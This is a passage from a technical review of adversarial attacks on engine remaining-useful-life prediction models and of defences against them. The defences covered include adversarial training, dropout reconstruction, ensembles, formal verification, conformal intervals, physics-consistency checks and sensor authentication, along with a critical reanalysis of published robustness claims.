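Minimising this favours a small *S* as well as a small error. In the earlier linear example, halving *S* would cut the error that an attacker can add at ε = 0.01 from 11.2 cycles to 5.6.

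However, *S* cannot shrink to zero, because the model has to respond to wear. Suppose a healthy engine has a target of 125 cycles, and no reading changes by more than 0.4 of its range by the time the engine fails. For the estimate to fall from 125 to zero, *S* must be at least 125 / 0.4, or about 312. An attacker can then shift the estimate by at least 3.1 cycles at ε = 0.01 and 94 cycles at ε = 0.3.

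A similar limit applies to any model. If changes within ε can make a healthy engine's window and a worn engine's window identical, the model has to give both engines the same estimate. If the engines have 125 and 15 cycles left, that estimate is wrong by at least 55 cycles for one of them. On sensor 2, the compressor outlet temperature, wear raises the average reading by about 0.36 of its range. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can close a gap of up to 0.6 by moving the two engines' readings towards each other.

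Some other sensors may move further than sensor 2, so this does not show that an attacker can make whole windows identical at ε = 0.3. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any window with any other, because the normalised readings run from 0 to 1. No training method can then beat a model that gives every engine the same estimate, which has an RMSE of about 42 cycles on the 100 FD001 test engines.

### Attacked examples made in advance

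A less compute-intensive method attacks the ordinary network once, adds the altered windows to the training data and trains on the mixture. Training then covers only those particular perturbations. FGSM, for example, moves almost every reading by exactly ε, and a network may learn to recognise and undo that pattern while staying sensitive to other changes.

Krishan and colleagues used this method on their hard-disk model. Training on BIM examples cut its RMSE under the strongest BIM attack from 0.361 days to 0.013 days (about 19 minutes).

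The error without an attack also fell, from 0.0715 to 0.0129 days, although adversarial training usually makes a model slightly less accurate on clean data. The original model may have needed more training, in which case part of the gain came from the extra training rather than from exposure to attacks. The error under attack was oddly constant, at 0.013 days for all five budgets, even though the largest budget is more than three times the smallest. The description of the tests doesn't make clear whether the researchers recomputed BIM for the hardened model. If they reused perturbations made for the original model, a constant error would be unsurprising.

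Disturbing the gradients inside each layer during training was less effective than altering the training data. Under the strongest BIM attack, the RMSE was 0.269 days when the disturbance had a fixed size and 0.082 days when its size was random. Under the weakest FGSM attack, both versions had slightly larger errors than the undefended model.

For wind turbines, Tusher and colleagues compared adversarial training with an LSTM that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The autoencoder made predictions more stable, but adversarial training gave better protection. Their attacks followed preset patterns, so they did not test the models against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

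### Random noise, dropout and reconstruction

Adding random noise to the training data is simpler still, because it doesn't require running an attack. Zhou and colleagues trained a second copy of their FD001 model on data with added Gaussian noise, bounded at 0.10, and left the target RULs unchanged.

Training on noise is a poor substitute for training on attacks because most of the noise's effects on the estimate cancel, as in the linear example. Noisy training data almost never includes changes that all push the estimate in the same direction.

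The researchers also tested a defence that works at the time of prediction and can use an existing model:

1. Set a random share of the readings in the window to zero.
2. Fill the gaps with an autoencoder.
3. Estimate RUL from the rebuilt window.
4. Repeat with new random gaps until there are ten estimates.
5. Sort the estimates and average five of them.

The system averages five estimates, chosen according to how the model behaves when attacked with training data. If the attacks mostly raise the model's estimates, the system averages the five lowest. If the attacks mostly lower them, it averages the five highest. Otherwise, it averages the middle five.

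In the basic version, every sensor has the same chance of losing a reading. A second version varies that chance from half to one and a half times the base rate, using the correlations between sensors on the same engine component. The researchers expected an attack to push closely related sensors in the same direction, so removing more of their readings should disrupt the attack.

The table gives the mean absolute error in cycles under the highest-RUL attack, with a base dropout rate of 40%.

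| Defence | No attack | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 45.9 | 75.3 |
| Noise in training | 16.6 | 74.1 | 127.9 |
| Dropout at equal rates | 18.4 | 37.6 | 59.7 |
| Dropout by component | 19.1 | 20.3 | 50.1 |
| Noise and dropout by component | 20.7 | 22.6 | 36.4 |

Noise alone did not make the model more accurate under any of these conditions, and it made the model much less accurate under attack. Under the lowest-RUL attack, it made little difference. The error was 32.2 cycles instead of 34.2 at ε = 0.02, and 60.2 instead of 58.2 at ε = 0.10. Noise did help the classifier that predicts whether an engine is close to failure, raising its accuracy at ε = 0.02 from 55.9% to 75.3%. A defence that protects a classifier may therefore harm an RUL model trained on the same data.

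Dropout by component looks much better. At ε = 0.02 it reduced the error from 45.9 to 20.3 cycles, although it raised the error without an attack by 5.7 cycles. Adding noise to the training data improved the result at the larger budget. The combined defence has an error of 20.7 cycles on clean data, over 50% more than the undefended model, so an operator would get less accurate predictions every day in exchange for this protection.

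The protection may also be weaker than it appears from the table. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both the predictor and the defence, but the gradients they describe come from the predictor alone. An attacker who accounted for the defence would draw many random sets of gaps at each step, pass each resulting window through the autoencoder and average the gradients. This would favour changes that survive the dropout and reconstruction. If the system always averages the five lowest estimates, it also helps an attacker who wants a false alarm.

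### Stacked ensembles

A stacked ensemble feeds the estimates of several networks to a second model, which learns how to combine them. If the second model learned from estimates for the same windows the networks were trained on, it would give too much weight to a network that had overfitted them. Hossain and colleagues, who built their ensemble for accuracy, avoid this by splitting the training windows into five parts. They train each network on four parts and use it to make estimates for the fifth, then rotate, so the second model learns only from estimates for windows that were left out of the networks' training.

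Gungor and colleagues built a stacked ensemble to resist attacks, using an iterative procedure to select the most resilient of their ten networks. They measured resilience by how much an attack multiplies the error. The ensemble was on average 48% more resilient than the best single network, and up to 60% more. If 48% more resilient means that the error multiple is 48% smaller, an error that grew 5.2-fold on the best single network would grow 2.7-fold on the ensemble.

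Combining networks helps to the extent that an attack affects them differently. In the weakest case of BIM transfer between RUL networks, the transferred attack caused 58% as much extra error as a direct one. Suppose a perturbation raises its target network's estimate by 40 cycles and two other networks' estimates by 58% of that, or about 23 cycles each. The average of the three then rises by 29 cycles, so the ensemble removes little more than a quarter of the shift.

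An attacker who has every network's parameters can do better by targeting the average prediction directly, because its gradient is the average of the networks' gradients. In *ConfGuard*, the average of three LSTMs still moved by 65.3 cycles under one fixed perturbation. Those LSTMs differed only in their random starting points, so a mixture of network types should offer more protection. Researchers have to compute the attack on the complete ensemble to measure how much more. If one model in the ensemble is a set of decision trees, which has no useful gradient, an attacker can target the average of the networks instead.

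### The 54-fold improvement reported in 2023

Kundu and colleagues report that "approximate adversarial training" made their models up to 54 times more robust, the largest improvement claimed for any of these defences. The method trains on attacked examples generated beforehand with FGSM, BIM and both forms of PGD. It averages the gradient over batches of these examples and divides the network's weights into groups. It then replaces each weight *w* with an approximation from a fitted curve, *q*₀ + *q*₁*w* + *q*₂*w*².

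The idea comes from computer chips, where other researchers had used slightly inaccurate multipliers to disrupt attacks. Kundu and colleagues argue that an attacker may not know about the approximation. Not knowing would not stop a white-box attacker, who can compute the gradient from the final weights however they were produced.

The printed algorithm cannot have produced the results. Its first loop goes through an empty list, so it never makes any attacked examples. Its training step uses derivatives with respect to the readings instead of the weights, and adds them where it should subtract.

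The 54-fold figure is a ratio of increases in RMSE. For the CNN under BIM at ε = 0.3, the paper gives these values for its method and for ordinary adversarial training, which also uses examples made beforehand:

| CNN under BIM, ε = 0.3 | Ordinary | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE increase without the defence | 23.31 | 20.12 |
| RMSE increase with the defence | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Ratio | 43 | 54 |

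A ratio like this exaggerates small differences because it grows without limit as the remaining increase approaches zero. The RMSE itself fell from 31.23 cycles to about 8.29, a 3.8-fold reduction.

The paper also states that approximate training is "11X" more robust than ordinary adversarial training. The 11 is the difference between the ratios, 54 − 43. Dividing them gives a factor of 1.26, and the two defended models differ by 0.17 cycles. The ratios also use different baselines. The first row describes the same undefended CNN under the same attack, so both values should be 23.31.

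The results for the GRU at ε = 1.3 raise a more serious problem.

| RMSE of the GRU in cycles | No defence | Ordinary | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.77 | 5.97 | 5.90 |
| FGSM | 32.78 | 7.67 | 5.65 |
| BIM | 61.34 | 8.19 | 6.29 |
| PGD | 75.53 | 8.95 | 7.70 |
| PGD with restarts | 82.89 | 9.21 | 8.05 |

The GRU with approximate training had a smaller error under FGSM than with no attack. An attacker can always leave the readings alone, so an attack that maximised the error could never bring it below 5.90, the error with no attack. FGSM can miss the maximum by taking too large a step, but the same result would appear if the researchers reused perturbations made for the undefended GRU. They do not say which model they used to craft the test examples.

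The other three attacks raised the error, but by too little to be believable. A budget of 1.3 lets an attacker replace any window with any other, so the worst-case RMSE must be at least that of a constant estimate, which is about 42 cycles for the full test set. The figure for the 37 engines used here would differ, but it would still be far above 8. All eight results for the defended GRUs are therefore far below the true worst case.

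The errors in the last column are only 1.1 to 1.4 times lower than those after ordinary adversarial training. Kundu and colleagues describe this difference as 5.8 to 10.3 times, but those multiples come from a comparison with the undefended GRU.

The results at ε = 0.3 are suspicious for a similar reason. BIM raised the defended CNN's RMSE only from 8.08 to 8.29. Changes of 0.3 in every reading should have a larger effect on a model that can still distinguish a worn engine from a healthy one. The defence also worked best when the training examples had the same budget as the test. After training at budgets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the CNN's RMSE under BIM was 1.14, 0.37, 0.60 and 1.05 cycles above its original value, respectively. This would fit a network that had learned to undo one kind of perturbation, although training at a larger budget could also be harder for other reasons.

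### Recomputing the attack against the defence

Defending a network changes which perturbation damages it most, so a fair test uses an attack re-optimised against the defended network.

Without this step, a test can be badly misleading, as the linear model shows. Suppose a defence reverses the signs of half of the 1,120 derivatives but leaves their sizes at 1. The old perturbation, with ε = 0.01, raises the estimate by 5.6 cycles through one half of the readings and lowers it by 5.6 through the other. The total shift is zero, so the defence appears perfect, but an attacker who recomputes the perturbation can still shift the estimate by the full 11.2 cycles.

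Published results can reveal a weak attack even when a paper does not explain how the researchers made it. If an attack really finds the largest error within its budget, then

- the error under attack is never below the error without one,
- the error never falls as ε grows, and
- once ε covers the full range of every sensor, the error is at least that of a constant estimate.

The 2023 results for the GRU fail the first and third tests. Passing all three would not prove that an attack is strong, because a mediocre attack can also cause errors that grow with ε.

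*ConfGuard* reports tests of adversarial training on FD001 against a fixed universal perturbation and a re-optimised attack. Under the fixed perturbation, the defended model gave false alarms in 3.7% of healthy windows, compared with 70.2% for the undefended model. Under the re-optimised attack, tested on 1,000 healthy windows, the defended model's false-alarm rate was 48.5%. With adversarial training, the RMSE on clean data rose from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles.

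Adversarial training clearly helps against an attacker who has prepared one perturbation for the original model and cannot update it. In the first test, it removed about 95% of false alarms with a 4% loss of accuracy. In the second test, however, an attacker who adapted could still cause a false alarm in nearly half of healthy windows. The training may still provide some protection against this attacker, because the rate for a re-optimised attack on the undefended model could be much higher than 70.2%. *ConfGuard* does not report that rate.

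### Proving a limit on the estimate

Formal verification calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every perturbation within ε, including any that no attack has found. These limits give an upper bound on the worst possible error, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound.

A tiny network with two readings shows how this works. Let the readings be *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, and let

- *h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
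- *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a* + 0.2)
- estimated RUL = 100 × (*h*₁ + *h*₂)

The estimate is 100 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 20 cycles. With ε = 0.1, *a* can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* from 0.3 to 0.5, so *a* − *b* lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Then *h*₁ and *h*₂ can each be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Adding the extremes gives the estimate a range of 0 to 60 cycles.

This range is valid but too wide, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ cannot both be 0.3 at once. A verifier can narrow it by splitting the problem according to which of the two values are above zero:

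| *a* − *b* | Values above zero | Estimated RUL |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0 | *h*₂ | 20 to 30 |
| 0 to 0.2 | *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | *h*₁ | 20 to 30 |

The exact range is therefore 20 to 30 cycles. A perturbation within the budget can raise the estimate by at most 10 cycles and cannot lower it.

Splitting takes three cases here, but the number can double with each unit added to the network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly, and describes verification as impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. That limit is out of date for some networks and properties, because the tool competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes benchmarks based on vision transformers and VGG16,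 a large image network. A benchmark's inclusion does not mean that the tools can solve every problem in it.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, replaces each nonlinear function in the network with straight lines that stay above and below it, then carries these limits from layer to layer on a graphics processor. When the limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. A tool scores 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it. From 2026, they no longer accept counterexamples whose inputs fall even slightly outside the permitted range.

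*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes an RUL benchmark from the aircraft-equipment company Collins Aerospace. The benchmark also appears in the competition's 2026 edition. It contains three CNNs that differ in number of filters and input size. Collins wanted to give verification researchers a realistic aviation problem, because certification authorities will expect strong evidence for safety-critical functions. The company lists maintenance, flight preparation, and informing pilots about the state of components during a flight as uses for RUL estimates.

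The benchmark has three kinds of property. Robustness requires the estimated RUL to stay close to its original value when readings change slightly. Monotonicity requires the estimate to move in a consistent direction as a reading rises or falls. This is particularly useful against attacks that suppress maintenance, because it would prevent an attacker from raising the estimate by making an engine look more worn. The third kind requires the estimate to stay within a set range whenever the readings are within their own set ranges.

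The competition ranks tools rather than RUL models, and a counterexample earns as many points as a proof, so a high score on the Collins benchmark does not mean that its networks are safe. Results for CNNs also do not carry over directly to recurrent networks. The LSTM that Kundu and colleagues attacked has four layers of 100 units and processes 80 cycles, so a verifier has to follow 32,000 unit states, each involving five nonlinear functions, for a total of 160,000. The software library behind α,β-CROWN supports recurrent networks, but bounds that are slightly loose at each cycle can become very wide after 80.

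Verification could also help when an attacker may already have altered the readings. If no reading has changed by more than ε, the true window lies within ε of the one the model received, so a verifier can calculate a range that must contain the model's estimate for the true readings. Suppose the model estimates 62 cycles, the verified range is 20 to 75, and the maintenance threshold is 25. A cautious planner would service the engine now, even though the model's estimate is above the threshold.

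The planner would have to choose ε without knowing how much an intruder had changed the readings. If ε is too small, the guarantee may not cover the attack. If it is too large, the range will include failure for almost every engine, and the planner will have to maintain healthy ones.

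## Detecting corrupted readings and impossible predictions

A detector leaves the RUL model unchanged and checks for signs that someone has altered its input. It can examine the sensor readings, the model's uncertainty or how predictions change from one cycle to the next. When something looks wrong, the system withholds the estimate and refers the decision to a person.

### Checks on the readings

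Fixed limits on each reading catch only gross errors, partly because they don't account for correlations between sensors. In FD001, the temperatures at the compressor and turbine outlets both rise as the compressor wears. A high turbine temperature with a low compressor temperature therefore suggests a false reading, even if each value is within its limits.

The Mahalanobis distance expresses this mismatch as a number. It measures how far a set of readings lies from the average of normal data, allowing for each sensor's usual spread and for how the sensors move together. For two sensors,

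distance² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

where *a* and *b* are the readings' differences from their averages, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the sensors. Suppose *r* is 0.9. If both readings are 2 standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is 8.9. A range check set at 3 standard deviations would accept both pairs. A limit of 3 on the Mahalanobis distance would reject the second pair, along with about 1% of normal pairs if the readings follow a normal distribution.

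The method is harder to apply to a whole window, because a window of 420 readings has about 88,000 pairwise correlations and FD001 has only 100 training engines from which to estimate them. Designers can avoid this problem by summarising each window first. In 2023, Gungor and colleagues did this with statistical features, measures from chaos theory and an autoencoder, then trained two detectors on clean C-MAPSS data. One, the local outlier factor, flags a sample when the data around it are much sparser than the data around its nearest neighbours. It achieved an average F2 score of 89%. The other, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the normal data and reached at most 63%.

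The F2 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are real, and gives more weight to the first. A detector that caught 95% of attacks would still score 89% if 30% of its alerts were false. The attacks in this test followed the prediction model's gradient and were not designed to evade the detector, so the scores apply to an attacker who does not know about it.

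Gungor and colleagues used the detector to choose between two RUL models, sending suspicious windows to an adversarially trained model and the rest to an ordinary one. This avoids the accuracy that adversarial training can lose on clean data, as long as the detector classifies the windows correctly. They report that this combination was up to 64.6% more robust than ordinary training and up to 52% more robust than adversarial training alone.

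Newer detectors come mainly from outside machine maintenance. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) describes one for medical devices that includes a filter for physiologically implausible readings. One of its test sets has 3,643 six-channel records from intensive-care monitors. The false data are single spikes, frozen readings, gradual drift or constant offsets, at four levels of severity. These patterns resemble common sensor faults, so the tests give little evidence of whether the detector would catch perturbations calculated from a model's gradient.

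### Conformal intervals

A model that estimates 62 cycles gives no indication of how wrong that number might be. Conformal prediction adds an interval that should contain the true RUL with a chosen probability. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, applied it to C-MAPSS. For 90% coverage, the basic version works as follows:

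1. Set some run-to-failure engines aside for calibration and train the model on the others.
2. Predict RUL for the calibration engines and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to each new estimate, and subtract it, to obtain the two ends of the interval.

With 19 calibration errors, the position is 18. If the 18th error is 24 cycles, an estimate of 62 cycles gives an interval from 38 to 86. A more accurate model has smaller calibration errors and therefore narrower intervals.

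The guarantee holds if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked together, so the chance that it is among the smallest 18 is 18/20, or 90%.

Even clean data can violate this condition if researchers split them carelessly. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared calibration on whole C-MAPSS engines with calibration on randomly chosen rows. Choosing rows at random puts cycles from the same engine in both the training and calibration data, which makes the calibration errors too small. With a 95% target, whole-engine calibration covered 96% of cases from unseen engines and row calibration covered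 90%. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage was 90% and 78%, respectively.

An attack breaks exchangeability because the calibration errors come from clean windows and the new error comes from an attacked one. Suppose a model correctly estimates that an engine has 22 cycles left, and an attack raises the estimate to 62. The interval shifts with the estimate, to between 38 and 86, and no longer contains the true value. Its width stays the same, so the width does not reveal the attack. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that imperceptible perturbations can drastically reduce coverage.

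Formal verification can restore the guarantee for perturbations up to a stated ε. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) extends the verified range by the conformal margin at both ends. In the earlier example, where that range was 20 to 75 cycles, a 24-cycle margin gives an interval from zero to 99 cycles. That interval is safe but nearly useless, because it is consistent with both immediate maintenance and no action.

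A second version of the method runs the verifier on the calibration windows in advance, so it needs no verification in service. Jeary and colleagues tested both versions on image classifiers and simulated control tasks, but not on RUL models. In these tests, both versions covered more cases than their target required.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) calibrates on attacked data instead. It found that coverage changes predictably with the strength of the calibration attack, and that a single calibration strength can keep coverage near the target across a range of real attack strengths. The operator still has to guess that range beforehand.

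### Predictions that contradict the engine's history

Checks on readings usually compare an engine with the rest of the fleet, where a healthy-looking window of readings is normal. Checking the engine's own history can reveal that it looked much less healthy one cycle earlier.

Without a repair, remaining life cannot rise. Below the 125-cycle cap, it falls by exactly one cycle per cycle of operation. Suppose a model makes these predictions on four consecutive cycles:

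50, 49, 48, 75

Consider a model that predicts 50, 49, 48 and 75 remaining cycles over four consecutive cycles. All four predictions lie in the normal range from 0 to 125. If the first three are right, the fourth should be 47, because 50 − 3, 49 − 2 and 48 − 1 all equal 47. The fourth prediction is therefore 28 cycles too high. A fourth prediction of 20 would be 27 cycles too low, which is also impossible if the earlier predictions are right.

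*ConfGuard* makes this comparison using up to 30 of the engine's most recent accepted predictions. It takes the median of the values carried forward, so one odd prediction has little effect. Near the cap, it allows the prediction either to stay level or to fall by one cycle for each cycle the engine runs.

Real estimates are noisy, so the check needs a tolerance. In a version that used only five past predictions, the tolerance was 18.2 cycles. The jump to 75 would trigger an escalation, but a prediction of 60, which is 13 cycles too high, would not.

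The researchers set the tolerance using complete records from clean engines. When they instead calibrated on individual windows with a target of 5%, the five-prediction version escalated 14.0% of clean windows, partly because rejected predictions do not enter the history, so one rejection can lead to several more. Calibrating on whole records reduced the rate to 3.4%. This method requires at least 19 engine records for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target, and it controls the average escalation rate across engines rather than the rate for the worst engine.

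On FD001, the researchers compared the 30-prediction version with a fixed range of permitted values. The attacker could move an estimate by up to 65 cycles in one step. With the fixed range, the attacker could suppress maintenance in 15.1% of critical windows (those with fewer than 25 cycles left) and cause false alarms in 52.9% of healthy windows. The physics check reduced these figures to 0% and 4.6%, but it also escalated 2.7% of clean windows.

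The fixed range escalated only 0.4% of clean windows, so the comparison is not quite even. On ten other engines, the researchers adjusted both checks to escalate about 4.5% of clean windows. Attacks could then cause false alarms in 62.6% of healthy windows with the fixed range and 8.2% with the physics check, so most of the improvement does not come from escalating more often. The zero result for suppression covers only attacks that prevent both maintenance and inspection, so an attack that downgrades immediate maintenance to an inspection could still succeed.

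*ConfGuard* also compares the physics check with two other detectors. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, and the other escalates when the uncertainty estimated from the model's three networks is too large.

| Detector | Clean windows escalated | False alarms, fixed perturbation | False alarms, re-optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | Not tested |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
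| Ensemble uncertainty | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Physics check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the three against a perturbation that didn't account for it, but it stopped only about half of the re-optimised attacks. The physics check's 4.6% applies to a one-step attack on an engine with a clean history, but slow, persistent drift still caused false alarms in 63.8% of healthy windows.

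### Repairs, new conditions and poor predictors

C-MAPSS engines run to failure without maintenance, so these results do not cover repairs, the most obvious exception to the rule. Replacing a worn compressor can raise an engine's true RUL from 48 cycles to several hundred. The check would reject the new estimate and keep rejecting later ones, because rejected predictions do not enter the history. It therefore has to restart its history when a verified maintenance record shows a repair. Partial repairs, such as washing a dirty compressor, are harder to handle because nobody knows exactly how much life they restore.

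Inspections can also strengthen the check. Updating the check's reference only at inspections every 25 cycles cut the false-alarm figure under persistent drift from 63.8% to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the figure was 65.5%, slightly worse than with the original method.

An uncorrupted forecast can also rise without a repair, because the one-cycle rule describes the true RUL, counted back from the moment of failure. If an airline moves an engine from dusty routes to cleaner ones, its expected life may increase. A bird strike can suddenly cut remaining life. Escalation is a sensible response to both, but a planner has to act quickly after a bird strike because the system withholds the correct low estimate.

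A Mahalanobis detector calibrated at sea level could flag ordinary cruise readings as an attack. The physics check is less exposed to this problem because it uses only predictions. On FD004, where operating conditions vary, it reduced reachable suppression from 80.8% to 9.9% of critical windows and reachable false alarms from 22.1% to 3.8% of healthy ones. It escalated 3.0% of clean windows, close to the FD001 rate.

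The coverage of conformal intervals depends more on the type of change. When Lawal and colleagues trained models on FD001 and tested them on FD003, which adds a fan fault, prediction errors typically grew by 40%, but the basic interval still covered 94% of cases, against a target of 95%. On five other engineering datasets, where test conditions lay outside the training range, coverage averaged only 46% across 11 methods. An interval that remains reliable under a new fault may therefore fail when an airline starts flying in hotter air than the training data cover.

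A poor predictor weakens the physics check without raising its rate of false alerts. In simulations for *ConfGuard*, an attacker could still cause false alarms in 5.5% of healthy windows when the predictor's errors had a standard deviation of 13 cycles and changed slowly. This rose to 28.5% when the standard deviation was 20 cycles and the errors were more erratic, and to 65.9% when the predictor stayed at the cap until late in life and then dropped abruptly. With all three predictors, the check escalated between 2% and 4% of clean windows, because calibration widens the tolerance to suit the predictor. A low rate of false alerts therefore doesn't show that the check offers much protection.

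The same problem appears in real data from the Porto metro compressor. The tolerance there was 2.5 days, wider than the 2-day threshold for immediate maintenance. Suppression was still possible in 18.3% of critical windows, down from 50.0% with a fixed range. The check escalated 7.5% of clean windows, above its 5% target, because the test data contained only two failures and the calibration method needs 19 records.

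### Authenticated and redundant sensors

Authentication can stop some false readings before they reach the model. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key. For each message, the sensor calculates a short code from the reading, a message counter and the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An intruder on the network without the key cannot change a reading unnoticed, and the receiver can use the counter to detect old messages that have been resent.

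A valid authentication code proves where a reading came from, but not that it is true, so a miscalibrated sensor sends false values with valid codes. Network authentication also does not protect readings once the edge computer has accepted them, so that computer needs its own access controls. Older equipment may be hard to upgrade. For example, a classic CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data, which leaves little room for a code.

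CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, includes a fictional plan for predictive maintenance on an industrial generator. The plan requires the operator to protect data both in transit and in storage, and to log every access or change. The guidance also recommends sending data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in, which would make it harder for an intruder in the maintenance system to reach the machines.

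For a separate example of a predictive-maintenance system, CISA recommends checking predicted downtime for statistical outliers and logging all inputs and outputs. The log would help investigators find which readings produced a suspicious estimate. But the generator plan lists only premature replacement as a risk of poor predictions, although a missed failure could be far more expensive.

Redundant sensors help detect false readings. If two thermometers on the same duct disagree, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone aren't enough to tell which. With three, the system can use the middle value. Readings of 642.3, 642.5 and 645.0 degrees give 642.5, and would still do so if the third reading were much higher. This protects against one false sensor, but not against an intruder who controls a network that all three share. Giving one of them a separate connection may protect the system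 better than adding a fourth sensor on the same cable. CISA also suggests that staff check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses.

A system that could identify the false sensor could keep using the others. The methods in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) aim to remove only the attacked readings before the data reaches an estimation model. They are trained only on clean data and do not require the number of attacked sensors to be known, even if those sensors change at every time step. The study covered only a few statistical models and had no suitable measured data, so the methods' performance on engine sensors is unknown.

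### Fixed-interval maintenance as a fallback

Every detector needs a plan for what happens after an alert. Escalating 2.7% of 10,196 clean windows in the FD001 test data would produce about 275 alerts. *ConfGuard* assumes half an hour per alert, so planners would spend almost 140 hours on these. Real attacks would probably be rare. If 10 windows in 10,000 had been falsified and the check caught all of them, only one alert in 28 would be genuine.

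An attacker may also want to cause alerts. In one *ConfGuard* test, a perturbation designed to do this forced escalation in 96.1% of cases. It caused no wrong maintenance decisions, but it made the automated system almost useless. Such an attack is at least easy to notice, because a fleet of 100 engines that normally produces about three alerts per cycle would suddenly produce almost a hundred.

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to write incident plans that include ways to bypass the AI. The natural fallback is maintenance at fixed intervals, which needs only a reliable count of flights or operating hours. One suspicious estimate might justify inspecting the engine concerned, while a sharp rise in alerts across the fleet could justify moving every engine to fixed intervals.

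*Predictive Maintenance* notes that fixed intervals cause operators to discard expensive engine parts with useful life left. In FD001, the shortest-lived training engine failed after 128 cycles, so servicing every engine at cycle 120 would have come before every failure. But the engines lasted 206 cycles on average, and this schedule would have used only 58% of that average life.

That cost is easier to accept for a few weeks than permanently, so the operator also needs a rule for when to return to the model, such as after a physical inspection and a check of the stored readings. The fallback requires staff who can still plan maintenance without the model. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it.
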